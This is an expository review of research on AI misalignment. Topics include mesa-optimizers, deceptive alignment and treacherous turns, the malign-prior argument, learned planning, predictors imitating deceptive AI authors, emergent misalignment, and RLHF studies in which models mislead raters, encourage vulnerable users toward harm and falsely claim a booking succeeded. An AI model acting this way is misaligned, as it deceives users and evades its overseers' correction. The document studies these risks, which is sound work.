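Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) worked out this problem in detail in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by an objective stored inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Many trained networks probably aren't optimizers either, because training did the searching and produced a large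 collection of rules of thumb. But training could also find a network that does some searching of its own, which is an *inner optimizer* (their word is "mesa-optimizer").

An inner optimizer's objective need not match the score used in training. Suppose a program gets a point whenever it reaches a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. A program that looks for routes to doors will score the same as one that looks for routes to red things. In a new maze with blue doors and red chairs, the program that looks for red things will go efficiently to a chair. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but gave them desires for things like food and company. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that people now use contraception, which reduces the number of descendants they leave.

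### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple formula to show when searching pays. Training has a total amount of effort P to spend. Producing a model that can search costs f, and the rest goes into tuning rules of thumb for N different kinds of problem. If searching is worth x on whatever problem comes up, the total for each kind of problem is

(P − f)/N + x.

As an invented example, let P be 1,000, f be 600 and x be 20. With ten kinds of problem, a model that searches gets (1,000 − 600)/10 + 20 = 60 for each, and a model that relies entirely on rules of thumb gets 1,000/10 = 100. With a hundred kinds, the model that searches gets 24 for each and the other gets 10. More varied problems therefore favour searching, and a model that predicts human writing faces about as varied a set of problems as possible.

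A search can also take up less space. A list of every turn in a long maze is longer than a short program that can solve any maze, so training that favours compact models might find the program even if it uses only one maze. Predicting people might also favour search, because people plan, and a model that predicts them well may need something like human judgement inside it, including motives for choosing one thing over another.

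Other considerations make a model less likely to learn search. Search takes time whenever the model answers, and developers typically use far more computing power to train a model than to produce any one answer, so it can be more efficient to work things out in advance. Training also improves a model by small steps, and it may never complete a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous inner optimizers, and that the conditions for producing them were very poorly understood. They mostly discussed reinforcement learning, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* says that inner optimizers can also arise in next-word prediction.

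### What a predictor might search for

A search inside a predictor would not by itself be alarming. A weather model might compare several possible storm tracks and keep the one that best fits the pressure readings. It would be searching for an accurate prediction, which is what its makers wanted.

To predict a grandmaster's next move, a model trained on records of chess games might search for moves that help White win. This is a search for an outcome, but the model uses the result only to guess what the grandmaster played, so it doesn't need to have winning as a goal. Similarly, a model with no goals of its own might write something harmful because it is predicting what a dangerous AI would write.

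This takeover scenario requires a model that searches through its possible answers for one that will have a particular effect on the world. Suppose a weather model somehow acquired the goal of having as many computers as possible run copies of it. It would forecast storms accurately for years, because accurate forecasts would lead people to install it on more computers. It would give a false forecast only when doing so would help its goal more than the damage to its reputation would hurt it.

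### The treacherous prediction

A reader of Demski's story about Predict-O-Matic described how this could happen in an idealised forecaster. The forecaster gives a weight to each of many hypotheses, which are different ways of making predictions. After every event, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave that event. When someone asks for a complicated prediction, such as the text of a president's next speech, it picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and reports its prediction.

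Some of the hypotheses might contain agents with goals. Suppose one of these starts with a millionth of the weight of an ordinary rule of thumb. On each of the next twenty questions, it assigns the right answer a probability of 100%, while the rule of thumb assigns it 50%. Its relative weight doubles with each question, growing about a million times in total. The two hypotheses now have about equal weight, so if there are no others, the agent produces about half of the forecaster's answers.

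Then a government asks whether a neighbouring country will attack tonight. The real chance is 1%. The agent predicts that if it says 99%, the government will hand its air defences to an automated system that nobody can later switch off, which suits the agent's goal. If no attack comes, the agent's weight relative to a hypothesis that gave the correct 1% falls about a hundredfold, but the government has already handed over its air defences. If the forecast alarms both countries so much that the neighbour attacks, the agent's relative weight instead rises about a hundredfold. People who work on AI risk call this a *treacherous turn*, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops when it no longer needs to.

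However, the agent had to out-predict its rivals to get this far. If some other hypothesis predicts equally well and has no goals, the agent's weight relative to that hypothesis stays at its starting value of a millionth. The scenario therefore requires a reason why the best predictors, or the simplest good ones, would contain agents.

In a neural network, the nearest equivalent to a weighted hypothesis is a process that training strengthens because it improves the predictions. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *deceptive alignment* for the case where a model scores well in training only because doing so serves a different goal. Such a model might be harder to correct than the idealised forecaster. If the developers stop training the model before they release it, a treacherous prediction won't weaken the process that produced it unless somebody notices and retrains the model.

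### Simulated agents in an ideal predictor

One argument tries to explain why the simplest good predictors would contain agents. It concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program, discards the ones whose output contradicts the data so far, and weights the rest by length, halving the weight for each extra bit. These weights are called the *Solomonoff prior*. No real computer could calculate them exactly, but many theorists treat them as a standard for good prediction.

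Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that agents could steer such a predictor, and Mark Xu explained the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Suppose someone uses the predictor to guess what a person will type next. One program might simulate the person and their room. Another might simulate the whole universe from the beginning and then pick out the keyboard. The second program could be shorter, because the universe may have begun in a simpler state than the room is in now. It would take an extremely long time to run, but a program's weight depends only on the length of its code.

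A third program might simulate a completely different universe, in which intelligent beings evolve and work out that somebody elsewhere is using this predictor. They could simulate our universe to find the right predictions, then put them wherever in their own world the program reads its output. Once the program had gained enough weight, they could change one prediction that affected an important decision here, for example to get people to write and run a program that serves the beings' goals.

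Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few fixed rules and can form very complicated patterns, to estimate how short such a program could be. The rules, a starting pattern and a place to read the output might take about 16 bytes. Xu guesses that anyone making an important decision with this predictor has at least a million bytes of observations available, so an extra 16 bytes to describe another universe would hardly matter. The beings can also ignore places where influence would be useless to them. Xu roughly estimates that this concentrates their efforts by a factor of at least a million, and that choosing only the important decisions concentrates them by another factor of a thousand. Together these factors are equivalent to about 30 bits of program length.

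Xu also considers several objections. One is that a program that predicts honestly and later stops seems to need extra code for the change, which would make it longer than one that stays honest. Xu replies that the program needs no such code, because the beings inside it would think of the plan themselves. Another objection is that the simplest places to read the output might be ones that the beings can't control, such as a cell that the program reads from the first moment, long before any life exists. Christiano answers that honest programs have a similar problem, since they too must specify an awkward place and time to start reading.

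Different groups of beings might also want opposite things and cancel each other out, but Xu thinks one especially simple universe could dominate, or a hundred groups could each try to exert influence with a 1% chance. It is harder to say whether any of them would bother, because simulating our history precisely enough to pick the right moment could take resources they would rather use for something else. Xu leaves open how much it would take.

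In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth came to give the argument some credence, with many reservations. His reason was that the ideal predictor doesn't account for being a physical thing that runs on a computer, so someone might be able to exploit it. A commenter replied that the conjectured counterexample might fail when somebody tried to formalise it, and that any machine people could build would only approximate the ideal. The last point seems the most important for real systems, because a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word and can't simulate a universe in that time. Still, the argument shows that favouring short explanations doesn't by itself rule out explanations that contain agents.

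### Planning inside game-playing networks

In 2019 the argument about inner optimizers was almost entirely theoretical. Researchers have since found planning inside several trained networks, including some that nobody designed to plan.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. The researchers used only the network, which takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move in a single pass. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker network didn't.

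They mainly tested the network by changing its internal activity at one square of the board and seeing how its answer changed. The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than most. Disturbing it could cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%, while disturbing the most sensitive uninvolved square would on average cut it only to about 37%. A simple classifier could also identify the later move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network could process information up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play, though this varied a lot between positions.

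Leela's developers train its network to predict how much the separate search program will explore each possible move, which makes the network closer to a pure predictor than it might seem. Training on a prediction task therefore did produce look-ahead, but the network's predictions also guide the games from which it later learns.

The look-ahead doesn't always determine the answer. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles where the network ranked the right move first at an intermediate stage but not at the end. The look-ahead worked normally, but later stages shifted the choice toward safer moves. When the researchers weakened that shift, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A search inside a model can therefore find the right answer without determining what the model does, which makes it harder to judge how dangerous a model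 is just from knowing that it contains a search.

Clearer evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network trained to play the game by reinforcement learning, without any built-in planning procedure. They asked whether it formed plans, whether it evaluated them, and whether the plans affected its actions.

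The researchers could read from the network's activity which way it would later push a box from each square. They also saw it drop routes that turned out to be blocked. To test whether these plans affected the network's moves, they built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Then they edited the network's activity to represent the long route. Depending on which layer they edited, the player took the long route 90–99% of the time and the box did so 56–81% of the time. Random edits of similar size worked at most 34% of the time.

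*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the method a similar network uses. The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. Erasing the stored information in the 59 channels that held routes cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Strengthening the connections that extend routes let the network solve a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

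### Planning a rhyme

Language models plan too, at least over short distances. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains why a little planning helps even with pure prediction. If the answer to a question is "an astronomer", a model has to determine that the word after the article begins with a vowel before it can predict "an" instead of "a".

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote the first word of that line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They then added the activity for either "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing 25 other poems, and the line ended with the chosen word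 in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, have since tested 23 models that anyone can download and reported planning in all of them, including base models, which are the closest thing to pure predictors. Planning was weaker in the base models than in the versions trained to follow instructions.

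Some of this may not be planning in any strong sense. A model could look back at the end of the first line when it needs a rhyme. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced models' activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The other models almost never did. The larger ones had information about the coming rhyme at the line break but seemed not to use it.

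Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a higher standard. They count a model as planning only if it represents a later word, and that representation both causes it to write the word and shapes the words before it. In the Qwen-3 family, the 14-billion-parameter version consistently passed a test like the astronomer one, and smaller versions failed it more often. With couplets, the researchers could change the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the rest of the line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than before.

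Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is of little use to models during ordinary training on text. If a model wrongly predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still sees the correct "an" before predicting the next word, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning it often has to, which could make planning more useful. If they are right, the later stages of training are more likely to produce strong planners than the first stage.

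These experiments show that training can produce planning that nobody programmed, but none of them found a pure predictor with a goal about the outside world. The networks planned how to win a chess game, get boxes onto targets or finish a line of verse, which their training or instructions called for. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise recovered a language model's beliefs about where its goal was and its multi-step plans, but the goal was part of the task.

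None of the experiments was designed to find an unwanted goal either. Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts a Sokoban player would use before they could look for them, and a hidden goal would be much harder to guess. Hanna and Ameisen think researchers could start from something a model did, such as making a particular suggestion, and trace back to its cause, but they note that few people have tried this.

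### How likely is it?

The best reason to doubt that a pure predictor would acquire goals other than prediction is that such goals don't help it predict text that already exists. A model with the goal of influencing an election would first have to calculate that predicting accurately now would help it do so later, and would then have to make the same prediction as a model without the goal. The first step uses some of the limited computation the model has for each word, so a model that skips it has more left for the prediction.

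Hubinger and colleagues agree that pressure for speed makes inner optimizers less likely, but they argue that if one arises anyway, the same pressure may give it a crude substitute for the intended goal. Their example is a child who cares only about leaving descendants. To avoid stubbing a toe, the child would have to work out that an injury might slightly reduce the chance of having children twenty years later, and it is much quicker to dislike pain. A predictor may have less need of a substitute than a child does, because its score is about as direct as a goal can be.

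However, a system's scores can't show which goal it has. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever a lamp lights up, and the only way to light it is to press a button and wait ten seconds. A robot whose goal is light and one whose goal is pressing buttons will both press the button as often as they can, so training in that room can't distinguish them, however long it lasts.

The problem is worse for predictors that understand their situation. Almost any long-term goal would give such a predictor a reason to be accurate during training, while only one goal is accuracy itself. We can't conclude from this that nearly all good predictors would have the wrong goals, because training may be much more likely to reach some goals than others. For example, infinitely many programs add correctly for a year and then start making mistakes, but nobody expects training on sums to produce one. Instead of counting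 possible goals, Bengio and colleagues have tried to bound how often training would produce a dangerous predictor.

Today's methods seem unlikely to give a goal about the outside world to a model trained only to predict existing text. This conclusion is weaker for a chatbot, because after that training, developers also reward it for how people react to its answers and for finishing long tasks. Larger models also seem to plan more, so results from a model with 14 billion parameters may be weak evidence about the biggest ones.

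### What would settle the question

If a model forecasts differently when its answer matters than when it doesn't, that would be evidence of an outside goal. Experimenters could ask a base model about events that have already happened but that it doesn't know about, such as last month's hospital admissions. In half of the cases they would tell it that a minister was waiting to act on the answer, and in the other half that the answer would go into an archive. Since nobody can change last month's admissions, a forecast aimed only at accuracy should be about the same in both. If the forecasts for ministers were consistently wrong in a direction that gave AI systems more responsibility, on subjects as different as hospitals and tax, that would be hard to explain without a goal. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could also find the goal in the model's activity and change the forecasts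 by editing it, as they did with the routes in Sokoban.

Finding no difference would be less informative, because a model waiting for a better opportunity would also answer honestly. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes a similar point about someone who turns left at a junction. An observer can't tell from the turn whether the person compared both roads or acted out of habit.

Researchers could get more convincing reassurance by planting goals in some predictors and asking a separate team to find them by examining the models' insides. If the team reliably found the planted goals and found nothing in ordinary predictors of the same size, that would be good evidence that the ordinary ones had none, though goals that arose naturally might be harder to spot. Researchers could also continue training the altered models on ordinary text. If the planted goals faded, that would support the view that a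 model trained only to predict won't keep such goals. If the goals survived and the predictions stayed just as accurate, that would support Hubinger and colleagues' worry that training can't remove a goal that doesn't affect the score.

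## A language model that predicts what a dangerous AI would write

Even if researchers could show that a predictor had no goals of its own, its answers could still be dangerous, because an accurate prediction of a manipulative text is itself manipulative. An actor who reads out a con man's sales pitch doesn't want to cheat anyone, but someone in the audience might still hand over their savings.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains how a language model could cause a catastrophe even if training went well and produced a model that only predicts text. Such a model treats a prompt as part of a document, infers what kind of author and circumstances probably produced it, and continues it accordingly. If the prompt is the first half of a football report, the author is probably a sportswriter, so the model writes what a sportswriter would.

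### Working out who the author is

Suppose a company asks the model for a paper that shows how to make superhuman AI safe. No human has managed this, so the model has to compare two unlikely explanations for such a paper. Either some people made an extraordinary breakthrough, or a very capable AI wrote it.

Bayes' rule shows how the comparison could come out. The numbers here are invented. Suppose 0.1% of authors are AIs, and that an AI produces work of this quality once in a hundred attempts, while a human does so once in a million. The probability that the author is an AI is then

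(0.001 × 0.01) / (0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.91.

So there is about a 91% chance that the author is an AI, even though only one author in a thousand is. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game would most likely have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a program.

The AI author might be honest, and then the paper could be very useful. But a deceptive AI might publish a method with a subtle flaw that leaves any AI built with it outside human control. The model would write its best prediction of that paper, including the flaw, without intending to deceive anyone. If the company then followed the method, it could build a real AI like the hypothetical deceptive author.

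Predicting what a dangerous AI would write can go wrong even if the model isn't superhuman and has never seen text by such an AI. The model only has to understand that dangerous AIs could exist and what they might try. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a human researcher doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write. That researcher's advice would be untrustworthy, even though the researcher has only human abilities.

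Asking repeatedly can add to the risk. If one in a hundred of the likely AI authors is deceptive, a single answer has about a 0.9% chance of imitating a deceptive one. If the chances are independent, a company that asks for 100 answers has about a 60% chance of getting at least one that does. But the chances might not be independent. If the model already predicts with certainty that advanced AIs will be deceptive, or that they won't, every answer will carry the same risk.

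### As AI text becomes more common

The result also depends on how much text AIs write. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated this from 5.1 million web pages collected between 2019 and 2026, correcting for AI detectors' mistakes. They found that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

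Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, but on over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. They counted the pages one detector flagged and did not make the same corrections, which may explain part of the gap.

The table repeats the calculation for different shares of AI authors. It assumes that humans and AIs are equally likely to produce a piece of ordinary text.

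| Share of authors that are AIs | Chance that an AI wrote an ordinary text | Chance that an AI wrote the superhuman text |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.9% |
| 24% | 24% | 99.97% |

Once AIs write a tenth of all text, which of the two estimates is right makes little difference for the superhuman text. The bigger change is to ordinary text, which the model can no longer assume a human wrote. But most AI text today comes from chatbots writing things like product descriptions, so an AI author is usually not dangerous.

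An older model already showed signs of predicting text as if an AI had written it. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "The future of AI", it produced a bland article that ended by stating that an AI writer had written it. However, its makers had also trained it to follow instructions, which may have made that statement more likely.

The calculation assumes that the text is certain to be superhuman, but the person writing the prompt can usually only claim that it is. When the researchers gave another version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it began by writing that there was no single solution. That is a reasonable prediction, since most web pages with such a title wouldn't contain a full solution. So a prompt that claims to introduce a brilliant paper may just produce a poor one. The argument is stronger if developers train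 the model on outputs that they have selected for quality, or if the prompt includes a long extract that really is brilliant.

### Asking for a human author

The obvious remedy is to ask the model for something that careful humans would write. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing circumstances in which a powerful AI is unlikely to exist. For example, a prompt might describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the computer chip factories, while a group of safety researchers keeps working for many years. The disaster can be hypothetical, because the model only has to predict what the researchers would write.

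This works only up to a point, because a prompt can include evidence about the world but can't guarantee that it is genuine. Suppose the model assigns a one in 10,000 chance that a deceptive superintelligence already exists and could fake whatever the prompt describes. If the described events had a one in 100 chance of happening naturally, the model should put the chance of fakery at about 1%. If they had a one in a million chance, fakery would be about a hundred times as likely as a natural cause. Describing an elaborate, AI-free world in which people make astonishing progress could therefore lead the model to assign a higher probability to fakery.

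Developers could instead train the model only on text from before powerful AI, but they would lose everything written since. They could also remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learned to predict only what humans would write. This would need very reliable detectors, but Visokay and colleagues had to correct for detectors that missed AI text and flagged human text. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, since a superintelligence could persuade people to write text that served its goals.

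The simplest remedy is to ask only for work that an ordinary research team could do, because the model can then predict an answer without attributing it to a superhuman author. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying increasingly ambitious prompts and stopping when the answers no longer improve, since going further would only add risk.

They hope that careful prompts could safely obtain anything a group of very capable people could do in, say, five years. A request for anything beyond that implies an AI author, and they know of no prompt that would make it safe. As the table shows, the rising share of AI text also makes careful prompts less effective, because even a modest request may lead the model to predict an AI author. The model would then be safe to use only if the AI authors it predicted were mostly harmless.

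Despite all this, Hubinger and colleagues considered carefully prompted predictors "the safest known way" to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from language models. Their main reason is that accurate prediction is a simple goal. A model that already understands the world needs little extra information to aim for accuracy, far less than it needs to aim for whatever people value. Training should therefore be less likely to replace prediction with a simpler, hidden goal. They also warn that the predictions might be self-fulfilling, and think checking a model's internal workings may be necessary. They claim only that the alternatives are worse, which is plausible, but most companies have since chosen an alternative by training their models heavily on tasks.

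### Does writing about dangerous AI make models dangerous?

Stories and articles about dangerous AIs could make a model behave badly if the model uses what it has read about AIs to predict how an AI would behave. Some researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where *misalignment* means that an AI's behaviour or goals conflict with what its developers intended. In the discussion under *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, a reader proposed training a small model on gloomy documents to see whether it got worse. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that scattering such text through the original training data would be a more interesting test.

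Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the training data about AI. Two versions received extra synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the data, that showed AIs facing important decisions and behaving badly (for one version) or well (for the other). Another version had most discussion of AI removed from its training data.

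The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of questions, each with two possible actions. One question asked the model to design its successor, which could be loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. Some questions matched scenarios in the synthetic documents, while others came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

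| What the model read about AI | Bad choices on matching questions | Bad choices on textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI that models were trained on clearly affected their answers, but the extra stories about bad AIs had surprisingly little effect. They made no difference on the textbook questions, and after further training as an assistant, the model trained on them made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Examples of good AI behavior had a much larger effect, which lasted through that further training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary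 web text.

Tice and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions and didn't train them by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. OpenAI did so in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, using a model similar to its o4-mini. It trained some copies on 230,000 of the good documents and others on 230,000 of the bad ones, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The two groups still differed in the expected direction on the original questions, but by less. They did not differ consistently in realistic conversations. On tests where the model acted as an agent, neither group differed significantly from a copy trained on no extra documents.

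In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can override what a model has read. Their models chose crews for trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of text about following the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit, that figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

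This suggests that the text a model is first trained on can decide its behaviour when later training leaves a choice open, but that very little contrary training is enough to outweigh that text. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* reaches a similar conclusion from another experiment, in which even simple further training removed most of the bad behaviour. The evidence gives people little reason to stop writing about AI risk.

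### Bad code and bad characters

Models can also infer their own character from what developers train them to write. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

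In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain this as another guess about the author. On their account, training on an answer makes the assistant more like a character who would give it. In an invented example, one programmer in a hundred is malicious and plants a security hole in half of their programs, while the others leave one in 1% of theirs. One flawed program raises the chance that its author is malicious from 1% to 34%, and a second by the same author raises it to 96%. If a teacher had asked for flawed code to show a class, any programmer would have supplied it, so the flaws would not change the chance that the author is malicious.

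In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Further training on about 200 harmless examples also removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

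*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of similar patterns in four other models. Strengthening individual patterns made the models misbehave up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. A model may therefore learn to play a villain from ordinary fiction, even when the villain is not an AI.

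Sometimes the character is recognisably an AI from a story. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, stopping partway through a sentence about not revealing its "secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers thought it extremely implausible that Claude's later training had encouraged this goal. The model was probably completing a familiar story.

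### After reinforcement learning

Hubinger and colleagues thought it was plausible but uncertain that a chatbot trained on human feedback is still a predictor. If so, the training would work like a permanent hidden prompt, such as "a very helpful assistant wrote this". But developers wouldn't know which prompt they had created, because "an AI pretending to be helpful wrote this" could produce the same answers during training.

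Alternatively, training might turn the predictor into an agent. Reinforcement learning could keep the planning that the model uses to imitate people and discard the rest of the imitation, leaving a system that plans how to get rewards. Developers can make this less likely by penalising the model for moving too far from its original predictions. Mathematically, training with this penalty amounts to updating those predictions on new evidence, but real training may not match the theory.

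This matters more now than it did in 2023. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* notes that companies greatly scaled up this later training during 2025, and raises the possibility that it will make models less like characters. Baines and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they trained one model by imitation on ambiguous examples, it was 34% more likely to follow the charter if it had read about the charter. When they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%. In a version that wrote out its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

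But reinforcement learning can also bring out a bad character. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving wrong answers in a few subjects, and it became malicious in others. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy". A reward is only a number and contains very little information about how a villain behaves, so the model had probably learned the character earlier.

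The original argument therefore seems strongest for a base model, or one with only a little further training. A model that has learned to solve hard problems through millions of rewarded attempts doesn't have to predict what a superhuman author would write to produce a superhuman proof. The 91% calculation is probably a poor guide to how it will answer. What it has read about AI could still affect its behaviour in situations that the rewarded attempts didn't cover, but what its developers rewarded probably matters more.

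## Chatbots trained on user approval: laboratory studies and GPT-4o

Chatbot developers reward their models partly for winning people's approval. A person compares two answers, or rates one with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. Asking a person about every answer would cost too much, so developers usually train a second model, called a *preference model*, to predict the ratings, and use its predictions as the reward. The whole method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

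This loop can greatly change a chatbot without anyone planning it. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 5% of its answers, and users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the flattering answers and 60% of the others. In each round, the developers train the next version to imitate the answers that got a thumbs-up. The odds of a flattering answer grow by a third every round, so flattery reaches 48% of answers after ten rounds and 94% after twenty.

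Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree *sycophancy*. It would be more worrying if a model learned to manipulate people, for example by hiding its mistakes or picking out those who are easy to exploit. Two experiments published in 2024 tested whether training on approval can also teach manipulation.

### Answers that only look right

People can only reward an answer for looking right to them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when a model learns to exploit this during training, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

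In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two preference models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a preference model. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, because students in a trial run had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

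| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased the share of correct answers. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in those columns comes from the wrong answers becoming more convincing. On the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence and argued consistently for wrong answers, where the earlier model had sometimes contradicted itself. Its programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these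 programs than on the earlier model's and still made more mistakes judging them.

The programming result is less surprising than the reading one, because rewarding a model for passing two simple tests almost amounts to rewarding programs that pass only simple tests. However, the reward matched the students' verdicts nearly as well as the students' verdicts matched each other. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often, which is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models had only 7 billion parameters and the raters were in a hurry, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current chatbot would mislead a patient expert.

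### A model that picks out two users in a hundred

A model usually has no information about a paid rater, but a user may tell it about a failing marriage or a drug habit and then rate its reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model might learn from such users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

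The experiment had four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them. In the second, it learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the chatbot's later answers more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, the model had a booking tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to tell them it had booked their trip.

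Most people who use a therapy chatbot presumably don't want encouragement to take drugs. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with exploitable users as a minority, down to 2%, and gave the model some background on each user. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and sensible advice to nearly everyone else. It could get the most approval this way because a bad answer to one user doesn't lower another user's rating. The background on most of the exploitable users included a hint that they were gullible, but the model also learned to target them without that hint.

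A company might not notice that its model behaves this way. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with users of whom 2% were exploitable scored about the same as before. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it did improve models' scores on the tests.

Williams and colleagues also had another language model discard harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model went from lying about having booked the trip to talking users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

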